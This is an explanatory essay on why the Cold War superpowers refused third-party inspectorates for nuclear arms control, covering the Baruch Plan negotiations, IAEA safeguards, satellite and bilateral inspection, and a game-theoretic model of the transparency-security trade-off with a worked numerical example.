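# Why the superpowers rejected third-party inspectorates for strategic arms control

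## What a third-party inspectorate is and what the superpowers used instead

From 1946 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Washington and Moscow negotiated on and off about limits on nuclear weapons. Every proposed limit raised the question of who would check compliance. One option was a third-party inspectorate, a standing body answerable to neither rival alone, whose staff check whether both keep an agreement. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants in much of the world.

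The two governments considered but never accepted such a body for their own strategic forces, mainly the long-range missiles and bombers that each could use against the other's homeland. Instead, they watched each other with satellites and, late in the Cold War, sent their own officials to inspect each other's bases. Three concerns recur in the negotiating record: the protection of military secrets, doubt that any inspector could be neutral, and the wish of each government to judge for itself whether the other had cheated. The United States and China would have to weigh the same concerns if they ever agreed to limit advanced AI.

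### Monitoring, verification and compliance judgment

Checking an agreement involves three jobs. Monitoring is collecting information about what the other side is doing. Verification is using that information to work out whether the other side is keeping the agreement. A compliance judgment is the formal or political decision about whether a party has broken it.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 missiles, and satellite photographs of one side's bases show 104 long tubes of the right size. Taking the photographs and counting the tubes is monitoring. Comparing the count with the treaty's wording is verification. Three of the tubes may be training dummies, which the treaty exempts, and a fourth may be an empty canister, so an analyst might conclude that probably 101 tubes count toward the limit, and possibly only 100. The other side's government then decides whether to announce that its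 rival has broken the treaty, ask quietly about the canister, or let a single missile pass. This decision, which the photographs can't settle, is the compliance judgment.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, contained a limit of this kind. It restricted the missiles each side could use to shoot down incoming warheads, allowing no more than 100 launchers in a deployment area and up to another fifteen at test ranges. After a 1974 protocol cut each side to one deployment area, a total of 112 launchers would comply with the treaty only if at least twelve of them were at test ranges.

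Negotiators can settle some questions in advance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It addressed the canister problem by counting certain launch canisters as missiles unless the owner could prove, "to the satisfaction of the other Party", that they held none.

Specialists divide the process in different ways. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, uses "monitoring" for gathering data and "verification" for a judgment made at the political level. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a longer process, in which analysts first try to identify an event as a violation and decision makers then evaluate how much it matters. The book's example shows why the two steps call for different people. SALT II, the strategic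 arms treaty of 1979, forbade changes of more than 5 per cent in the throw-weight (roughly, the payload) of an existing missile type. The available techniques might detect a change that small with only about 50 per cent confidence. Better analysis may reduce the doubt, but someone with political authority still has to decide how much doubt to act on.

A treaty or a government can therefore assign monitoring and verification to different bodies. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes one such division within the US government. When the president sends a treaty to the Senate, the State Department prepares a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies will probably supply a separate monitoring assessment at the Senate's request. A treaty could also divide the work between states and an outside body. Neutral inspectors could count the missiles and leave each government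 to judge compliance, or states could count them with their own satellites and an international council could vote on compliance.

### The powers an inspectorate can hold

Governments that create an inspectorate have to decide how much of this work to give it and what authority it will have. They can let it own facilities, enter sites, choose its own staff, keep and release findings, declare violations, and punish them.

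Ownership is the most sweeping of these. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the 1946 American study that led to the Baruch Plan, proposed that an international authority mine the world's uranium and thorium and run the refineries and plants that could yield bomb material. Nations would have kept safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. International ownership was meant to make violations easier to detect. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owners intended.

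The IAEA's powers are more modest. It uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Where safeguards apply, its statute gives inspectors access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. The director general appoints the staff, who may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on duty.

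Inspectors don't announce violations but report them to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of member states. Each member of the Board has one vote, and a majority decides most questions. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the offender does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can also cut off assistance and call for the return of materials. A separate article of the statute lets the agency suspend the offender's membership rights. The Security Council decides on heavier penalties, which any one of its five permanent members can block with a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) would have removed the veto for atomic violations.

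Each of an inspectorate's powers raises its own worries. A government afraid for its secrets will worry most about inspectors' right of entry and what happens to their findings. Doubts about neutrality concern the staff and whoever appoints them. A government that wants to choose its own response to cheating may object to an outside verdict even if the inspectors are honest and never leak.

### Three different refusals

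The common claim that the superpowers rejected international inspection conflates three refusals: to admit any inspectors, to admit inspectors from a third party, and to let anyone else judge compliance. The American and Soviet records differ on these refusals.

Of the two superpowers, only the Soviet Union long refused to admit any inspectors. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, recounts that the United States had long insisted on extensive on-site inspection and that the Soviets resisted until 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev changed course. He was then willing to go further than Washington on challenge inspections, which one side can demand at short notice because it suspects a violation. In September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, Moscow accepted for the first time that a foreign power could automatically inspect conventional forces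 deep in Soviet territory.

Even before 1986, the refusal was not total. Woolf (2011) notes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that a ban on underground nuclear tests failed partly because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections, which is a different dispute from whether to allow any. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 provided for observers at some explosions, but this provision was still untested when SIPRI's book appeared because the United States had not ratified the treaty.

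Neither superpower accepted third-party inspectors in any treaty on its strategic forces. The main exception on the American side was the 1946 proposal to put the bomb itself under an international authority, but it came to nothing. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, observe that the later nuclear treaties, unlike many multilateral ones, set up no autonomous organisation to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the limits.

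Ifft reports that as early as the 1970s France sought to provide international organisations with good satellite imagery, but the proposal failed for lack of American and Soviet support. This is clearer evidence of rejection than a gap in a treaty, which may exist only because nobody thought of filling it. Ifft gives no motive, but the two governments can hardly have been objecting to foreigners at their bases, since no inspector would have had to cross a border.

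The treaties gave no outside body the power to judge compliance. Each created a commission for questions about compliance, beginning with the Standing Consultative Commission of the ABM Treaty. Only the two parties sat on it, so neither could outvote the other, and the text let it "consider" doubtful situations but not rule on them. Podvig and Woolf write that, in practice, each state analysed the data itself and decided for itself whether the other was complying. Ifft notes that even a government's own inspection teams could identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a judgment might need evidence from other places and sources.

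In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to admit American inspectors to its missile bases, but both powers still refused third-party inspectors and third-party rulings on compliance. Soviet secrecy therefore cannot fully explain the refusal, though it explains much of the record before then.

### National technical means and bilateral inspection

One of the superpowers' two substitutes was national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors used to monitor a treaty. Woolf points out that both countries would have run such systems for ordinary intelligence even without a treaty. The treaties protected this monitoring and made it somewhat easier. The ABM Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately hiding things from it, though it did not require changes to existing construction practices.

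Later agreements required more. Under SALT II, similar weapons subject to different limits had to differ in ways the other side could observe from outside. The INF Treaty let each side ask, six times a year for up to three years, to view one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles. Within six hours, the other side had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out, then leave everything in view until twelve hours after the request.

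Diplomats called remote sensing "non-intrusive". SIPRI found the word strange, because satellites and listening posts gather extremely detailed information about a country and differ from inspectors chiefly in not entering its territory. The difference still mattered to the governments concerned. A satellite's owner needs nobody's permission to launch it and decides who sees the pictures.

Chayes argues that satellites gave an adequate picture of the two arsenals because nuclear systems at the time were large and fixed. Satellites were much less useful for monitoring chemical and biological weapons, and mobile missiles might also escape detection.

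Bilateral inspection, in which each treaty party sends its own officials to inspect the other, partly made up for the lack of a third-party inspectorate. Under the INF Treaty, each side could inspect the other's current and former missile sites 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for another five, for a total of 185 inspections. Each side could also make separate visits to check the opening inventory and watch the missiles being destroyed. In addition, each could station inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended bilateral inspection to long-range forces. Its inspectors could arrive at short notice and check that a deployed missile carried no more warheads than its owner had listed.

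These inspectors had the power of entry an international agency would have had, but they worked for one of the rivals and reported to its government. Each side's inspectors had the same rights abroad.

### Main episodes, 1946 to 1991

- **1946:** The United States presents the Baruch Plan in June; the Soviet Union abstains in the vote of 31 December, as *The Manhattan Project* records.
- **1955:** President Eisenhower proposes "open skies", mutual aerial photography of military sites, and Moscow declines.
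- **1957:** The IAEA's *Statute* comes into force on 29 July.
- **1959:** The Antarctic Treaty permits on-site inspection on a continent where it also bans military activity.
- **1963:** After years of argument over inspections, the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- **1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons and exempts the nuclear powers.
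- **1972:** The first strategic arms agreements (SALT I), including the ABM Treaty, rely on national technical means.
- **1979:** The two sides sign SALT II, which never enters into force.
- **1986:** At Reykjavik in October the Soviet Union agrees in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to the negotiating history in *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).
- **1987:** The INF Treaty introduces bilateral inspection at American and Soviet missile bases.
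- **1991:** START extends bilateral inspection to long-range missiles and bombers.

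## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal, 1946 to 1949

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international authority had taken charge of the world's atomic industry. The Soviet Union refused. The three years of talks that followed are the fullest early record of Moscow's objections to a third-party inspectorate, and they show how much outside inspection Washington was prepared to accept for itself.

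The two sides negotiated in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Leneice Wu's 1972 study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, traces the Commission's terms to a bargain that foreign ministers struck in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviets wanted the Commission to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The Americans wanted the work to go forward "by separate stages", so that they could withhold weapons information until controls existed. Each side accepted the other's condition, but by the summer they were arguing over both.

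### Why the American experts distrusted inspection

To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It recounts that the consultants set out to design an inspection system but unanimously concluded that inspection could not provide security as long as each nation ran its own atomic industry and had merely promised not to make bombs.

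The consultants' technical objection was that a power programme and a bomb programme share most of their stages. A reactor that produces heat for electricity can also turn uranium into plutonium for a bomb. If a treaty permitted one use and forbade the other, a mine, refinery or reactor would not in itself be illegal, and an inspector would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. The consultants could identify no single stage between the ore and the weapon at which outside checks would be reliable enough on their own, so inspectors would have to cover every stage. Inspectors would also need to understand the science as well as the people they were checking did, because they could not search intelligently for a type of factory they had never heard of.

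The consultants gave even more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the rare form of uranium used in bombs from the common one, would need 300 inspectors. These foreigners would question employees of every rank and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone. They doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Each visit would also call the host's honesty into question, and a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong motive to start a secret programme of its own.

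They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous operations, so that anyone else would commit a violation merely by possessing a uranium mine or a plutonium reactor. The authority would also do all the research on atomic explosives, while nations could run some power stations under licence. Its staff would learn about a country's atomic work mainly by taking part in it as engineers and advisers. If they suspected a hidden plant, they could take their evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which could ask the host government to let them in.

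The consultants did not think the authority could defend its own plants. A UN guard, they wrote, could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. They wanted plants and stockpiles spread among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants of their own. According to Wu, they estimated that a government would need about a year after such a seizure to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries, alone or together, could use that year to respond, by going to war if necessary. The authority would therefore raise the alarm, and national governments would decide what to do.

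Some of this scheme's technical assumptions did not hold up. The consultants believed that certain additives would make plutonium or uranium-235 useless for bombs without spoiling it for power, so they were willing to leave some power reactors to nations. Wu found that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated this "denaturing" in practice. The consultants also expected rich uranium deposits to occur only under special geological conditions, but prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had anticipated it. An authority built to the 1946 design would probably have needed much more ordinary inspection than its designers hoped.

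### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American case. The members of Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise his policies. Baruch set out *The Baruch Plan* in a speech on 14 June 1946, telling the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the idea of an international authority but departed somewhat from the consultants' design.

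Baruch first weakened the proposal that the international authority own the mines. Two members of his delegation had objected to it. Fred Searls, a mining engineer, doubted that anyone could manage all the world's uranium sources, and John Hancock, a banker, argued that no country would hand over an important mine just because uranium was one of its by-products. Baruch therefore proposed that the authority have "dominion" over the ores, a word loose enough to cover licensing and inspecting mines that stayed in national or private hands. The authority would own the uranium once it had been produced. This suited the mining companies, several of whose representatives had lobbied Baruch, but it made the plan harder to police. A national uranium mine would no longer be illegal in itself, so somebody would again have to check where its output went. When Hancock said that he preferred more inspection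 to more ownership, Acheson warned him that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main form of control. Hancock disagreed, and they did not settle the matter.

Baruch also demanded free passage in and out of every country for the authority's qualified representatives. The consultants had hoped to limit access from the start and to narrow it further as geologists ruled regions out.

Baruch's most personal contribution to the plan was its provision for punishment. The consultants had left enforcement out of their report because they considered it a political question. Baruch wanted the treaty to list serious offences, which the American delegation later specified as including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully obstructing its work. The Security Council would punish the offender, and no permanent member could block it. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*,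 a cable home from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch as saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

Baruch's reasoning was partly about time. He thought the consultants' estimate of a year's warning was too generous and put it at three months to a year. He told the Commission that another country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that the authority would itself be placing plants in several countries and the basic information would become common knowledge. He believed that a Security Council that one member could stall would not act quickly enough.

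Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz, whom Baruch consulted, also doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, but Truman sided with Baruch.

### The Soviet counter-proposals

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have required the parties to ban the making and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and pass laws to punish offenders. A committee would study how to check compliance. The United States would therefore have given up its bombs before anyone had agreed on who would inspect what. Gromyko's only direct response to Baruch's speech was to reject any weakening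 of the veto.

He was blunter at a private committee meeting in July. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his view that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only guarantee of control was cooperation among nations. He denied that Moscow wanted to rely solely on each country to deal with its own offenders, saying the Security Council could impose sanctions. Under the Charter, any permanent member could veto them.

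In June 1947 the Soviet side proposed a fuller scheme. It now accepted international inspection of declared atomic plants, but only at set intervals, and it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country. The Commission's majority complained that the Soviet position "virtually ignored" hidden plants, and the State Department thought the scheme was mostly about bookkeeping. Both criticisms had force, since a government that meant to cheat would be unlikely to build its bomb factory at a declared site.

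Gromyko had nevertheless conceded, at least on paper, that international officials could enter Soviet atomic plants. But Moscow would let them see only what it had chosen to show them, at times it could predict. This protected most of its secrets and gave other countries very little reassurance.

### Ownership and access

Gromyko called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He argued that an agency that ran mines and reactors would interfere in a country's internal life and end up deciding matters that belonged to the state. Baruch answered that every treaty takes away some sovereignty and that nations accept the loss freely, for their common advantage.

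The complaint had a practical basis, because whoever owns a large reactor has some say over who gets its electricity. Barnard and colleagues had calculated that about half of all atomic power would have to come from the authority's own plants, since the "safe" national reactors would run on fuel that only the authority's dangerous ones could make. They asked how an international agency would dispose of so much power inside a national economy but gave no firm answer, which left a major question open for a government that planned its whole economy from the centre.

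Some Americans also hoped that inspection would change Soviet society as well as detect violations. Wu describes a meeting at which John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, suggested that the plan might "alter Russia's closed society". Acheson discouraged the idea because he thought atomic control could not settle the basic quarrel between the two countries. But McCloy, a serious figure who had been assistant secretary of war, had described what Soviet officials feared.

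The Commission's majority tried to make the agency less alarming. Its second report, of September 1947, described ownership as a trust that the agency would hold for all member states jointly. It proposed that the treaty, rather than the agency, set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would gain a military advantage. It also drew up 21 rules for inspections and surveys, six of which dealt with suspected hidden sites. The rules borrowed from criminal procedure in requiring special consent or a warrant for certain searches. A national or international court would have to issue the warrant if the inspectors showed reasonable cause.

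This was an early design for challenge inspection, with a judge between the inspectors and the host country. It might have eased Soviet fears of inspectors wandering at will through factories, but it could not settle the question of who would appoint the judge, which worried Moscow because it was in a small minority at the UN. The Soviet delegation never bargained seriously over the details because it rejected the underlying principles.

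### Control first or disarmament first

Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. In the American scheme, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under control. The United States could keep its bombs until much later. Acheson's committee, in its letter forwarding the consultants' report, pointed out that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority was founded. That would happen "at some stage", which the American government would choose. Neither Baruch nor the three memoranda in which his delegation explained the plan gave a date. When Soviet delegates asked when the bombs would be given up, they were told it would happen once the controls clearly provided security for everyone.

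Moscow would thus have had to admit foreign geologists to look for uranium while the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford could keep producing material for bombs. The consultants had assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read the assurance too.

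The Soviet order of events was just as alarming to the Americans. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million men, and the United States was relying on the bomb to make up for the missing troops. Vannevar Bush, a scientist on Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the American monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union, which had kept its large armies, militarily superior. Gromyko's timetable would have produced that result in three months. The Soviet side even acknowledged that nothing could guarantee that a control treaty would follow.

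After six months of talks, the two sides were no closer to agreement. In December, on the day the Commission adopted its first report, Gromyko again demanded an early ban, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report instead made the ban part of a single comprehensive control treaty.

In 1947 the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant. A Soviet amendment called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The American delegate objected that breaking up a bomb's mechanism leaves the dangerous part, the plutonium or uranium, and that the treaty had to specify who would control it. The Soviet side agreed that nobody should destroy the material, but refused to discuss control of it separately from destruction of the bombs. The Americans had the stronger technical argument, but they still could not say when the bombs would be destroyed.

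### The veto

American officials had insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945. They knew it would paralyse the Security Council whenever the great powers fell out, and their experts had looked for a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone send American forces into action without American consent, and because they never expected Congress to agree. A year later Baruch proposed such an override for atomic offences.

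Baruch had other motives besides the short warning time. He had wanted to propose disarmament in all weapons, and being confined to atomic energy by Byrnes may have made him more determined to make that treaty airtight. He and his colleagues also assumed that the likeliest violator was the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and Soviet delegates were already using the veto freely on other matters. Gromyko said that it would be wrong, "and perhaps fatal", to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members, and he was not persuaded by Baruch's assurance that he meant only atomic offences.

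The veto mattered less than the heat of the argument suggests. If the violator was a great power, punishing it could mean a world war, and a clause removing the veto would not have made that decision any easier. The Americans also had a possible way around the veto. Article 51 of the Charter lets states defend themselves against armed attack, and the American delegation suggested that the treaty define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for atomic war. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official involved in early arms control talks, who judged that Baruch had allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". The argument over the veto drew attention away from inspection and ownership, where the Soviet position was harder to defend.

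The Soviet side proposed an amendment in 1947 that offered one possible opening. Under it, the control body would carry out inspections by its own rules, which would allow decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The phrase could have covered many decisions or almost none, but the American delegation did not ask Gromyko what he meant. Wu blames Baruch's insistence on his original terms, but Baruch had resigned by then, so his successors were responsible.

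The Americans should have asked the Soviet Union about inspections separately. A majority that can send inspectors to a factory has far less power than one that can authorise a war, so a government might accept the first but not the second. Because the American plan combined the two, it was impossible to find out whether the Soviet Union would have let itself be outvoted on inspections alone.

Washington soon went back to its older view of enforcement. In 1948 the Senate passed a resolution in favour of ending the veto on the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members. The Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would oppose ending the veto on the use of force, since none would let others send its troops into action without its consent.

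### From majority to deadlock

The talks produced one apparent sign of progress in the autumn of 1946, when the Commission's scientific committee reported that the available facts gave no reason to think effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind them was incomplete. Most of it had come from the United States, which was still keeping the rest secret.

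The Commission approved its first report at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch and his staff then resigned. The Commission approved its second report in September 1947, again with ten votes in favor, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland abstained. The Security Council was occupied with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, and did not take up the second report.

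In May 1948 the Commission declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work. According to the United Nations record of the Security Council debate, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitri Manuilsky, accused the United States of proposing the suspension in order to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a nonbinding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The Assembly also insisted that the talks continue, and they lasted until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

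### Why the talks failed

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right, but the causes were not equally strong.

Soviet secrecy was extreme in these years. Wu quotes a historian who judged that travel for foreigners was more restricted between 1946 and 1954 than during the purges of the 1930s. The Soviet Union benefited from Western ignorance of how badly the war had weakened it, and inspectors would have ended that ignorance. Wu also reports the historian Joseph Lieberman's suggestion that Moscow might have given way on inspectors if the West had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere, though she adds that nobody can prove or disprove this.

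Moscow also had a bomb programme to protect. It had resumed nuclear research during the war and sped it up after Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the programme before it produced a weapon. American officials badly misjudged how much this mattered, because they disagreed about how far along the Russians were. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had correctly estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years more likely, and Byrnes told Baruch's team that the Russians apparently knew nothing. If Stalin's scientists were giving him an estimate similar to Bush and Conant's, he could expect to have a bomb before any international authority was fully operating.

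The Soviet documents that have since come to light are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of such documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid careful attention to the Soviet position at the UN, though they did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This attention extended to drafting. Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted on 5 December for the Commission's report. But a government that wanted to refuse without taking the blame would also have to read closely, so this attention doesn't prove that the Soviets wanted to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have done comparatively little work on the Soviet side, so any confident account of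 Stalin's motives calls for caution.

The American monopoly gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with secrecy. Under the plan, even a completely open Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project at once in return for an American promise to disarm on an unstated date. After the last American bomb was gone, American engineers would still have known how to build another, and Soviet engineers would not. Wu notes that Soviet governments generally disliked negotiating from military inferiority, and that in the late 1960s they were slow to begin strategic arms talks until they had drawn level. The monopoly and the Soviet bomb programme are parts of the same explanation, because the monopoly gave Stalin a reason to want a bomb and the programme gave him a reason to wait for one.

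The pro-American majority at the UN probably counted for less, but it bears directly on whether an inspectorate can be neutral. An authority under the UN would have answered to governments that had just voted ten to none for the American plan. Even if its staff had been fair, Moscow would still have had to trust the people who appointed them and acted on their findings. Wu calls the effect of this on Soviet thinking a matter for speculation. The Soviet delegation defended the veto from its first speech and later offered majority voting only in unspecified cases, which suggests that the effect was considerable. Because Washington could count on the majority, it would have given up little by surrendering its own veto, as Baruch proposed.

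Baruch's rigidity explains the bitterness of the talks better than their failure. Moscow rejected international ownership, an idea he had inherited and diluted, and the order of steps the Americans proposed, which dated from Acheson's committee. He left after about six months, and nearly three more years of talks without him also failed. He does deserve much of the blame for making the veto central to the dispute.

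The charge that Washington was insincere is harder to dismiss. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up any hope it had for international control by mid-1946, when Baruch presented his plan. In July Truman told him that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. That month the US military tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Wu found that the officials who drew up the plan had said very little about what the Soviet Union might accept. After the deadlock of early 1947, some of them wanted to withdraw from the talks, but America's allies talked them out of it.

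This pessimism does not amount to bad faith. Nothing in this record suggests that Lilienthal's group was pretending, and most governments with a monopoly on the bomb would have set Truman's condition. Had Gromyko accepted the plan, the administration would have had to name a date for giving up its weapons and then win the consent of Congress. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already required Baruch's written assurance that there would be "no disclosures without safeguards". Because the Soviet Union refused, Truman never had to find out whether Congress would consent.

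## Military secrets and the objection that inspection is espionage

By 1950 both powers had the bomb, so Moscow could no longer complain that inspection would preserve an American monopoly. Soviet negotiators still resisted foreign inspectors until 1986, repeatedly arguing that the inspectors would be spies. American officials often treated this as an excuse, though some privately worried just as much about Soviet inspectors in American factories.

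The objection rests on three premises:

1. Inspection that is good enough to catch cheating also reveals things the treaty has nothing to do with. Someone who checks a base for forbidden missiles will also see its radars, its guards and the state of its equipment.
2. The rival could use this extra information in a war or an arms race.
3. The harm would outweigh whatever the inspected country gained from the treaty.

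Few officials on either side disputed the first two claims. Whether the third is true depends on the weapon, the treaty and the balance of forces at the time. A government can also assert it without believing it, because protecting secrets sounds like a more respectable reason to refuse inspection than wanting to keep building missiles. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of its 1985 book, warned that it had never been clear how far complaints about verification were sincere and how far they were a convenient way to prevent agreement.

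### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modeled the objection mathematically. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing in advance to the bargain they would otherwise reach after arming. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman found this incomplete because a state could remove the fear by letting its rival inspect its arms.

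Their model has an arming state, which can pay to try to build a new weapon in each round of the game, and a monitoring state, which wants to stop it. The monitoring state can tolerate the arming, respond with war or its own arms build-up (the model treats both as "conflict"), or offer concessions in return for restraint. The arming state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on satellites and spies, or open itself to inspectors. The transparency-security trade-off is that opening up makes cheating easier to detect but may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict.

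A closed deal, which relies on outside monitoring alone, is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat for one round. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success improves the arming state's position from P, its value without a deal, to N. The discount factor δ applies because the benefit arrives a round later. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. The deal creates a surplus S by avoiding the costs of arming or conflict, and the monitoring state can offer up to that much as a reward for good behaviour. The cheat loses the reward if arming succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes public. It also loses the reward if arming fails but the monitoring state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ.

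An open deal, which admits inspectors, must meet two conditions. Coe and Vaynman call one the transparency requirement. It has the same form as the condition for a closed deal, but with the higher chance of detection that inspectors provide. The punishment may also be harsher, since the monitoring state can attack a cheat whose doors are still open. The security requirement can be written as

E + [λN + (1 − λ)P − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

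Here E is what the monitoring state could get by using what its inspectors had seen in a conflict. The bracket is what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. Each side must receive at least its own amount to stay in the deal, so the two amounts cannot add up to more than the total available, which is on the right.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the conditions. Suppose that the two states are dividing something worth 1 in each round, and that a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now. All the rounds together are then worth 10. A round of arming uses up 0.2 and has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Success would be worth 9 to the arming state. A conflict before arming succeeds would leave each side with 4 and destroy the other 2.

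Without a deal, the arming state keeps trying to arm until it succeeds. This uses up an expected 1.05 or so in present value, leaving 8.95 to divide. The arming state will accept 4, since it could get no more by fighting. The monitoring state keeps 4.95, which is more than the 4 it would get from a conflict, so it tolerates the arming. The surplus from a deal is the 1.05 it would save. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives the general formulas behind these figures.

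A state that secretly arms for one round under a closed deal has a one-in-ten chance of moving from 4 to 9. That chance is worth 0.45 after discounting, or 0.25 after also subtracting the cost of arming. The state risks losing the surplus, worth about 0.95 after discounting. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing the surplus reaches 0.25/0.95, or about 26 per cent. The one-in-ten chance of success accounts for 10 points of that, and detection has to account for the rest. Outside monitoring is therefore good enough if it has about an 18 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in each round.

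If satellites and spies cannot reach the required 18 per cent, the deal needs inspectors. The arming state could throw them out and begin to arm, which would be worth 4.28 to it, so the deal must give it at least that much, leaving no more than 5.72 for the monitoring state. A deal is still possible if the inspectors' discoveries would raise the value of conflict to the monitoring state from 4 to 5. But if they would raise it to 6, the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep any bargain the arming state could accept. The arming state can foresee this and will refuse to let the inspectors in.

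These figures depend heavily on how quickly a state can arm. If the chance of success in each round doubles to one in five, the required detection rate rises from 18 per cent to about 74 per cent, and the ceiling on the monitoring state's value from conflict falls from 5.72 to about 4.4. A weapon that a country can build quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, but the inspectors must reveal much less.

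In this model, a state with no forbidden weapons may still refuse inspection to protect its chances in a conflict, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the arming state could allow enough inspection to make detection of any cheating almost certain.

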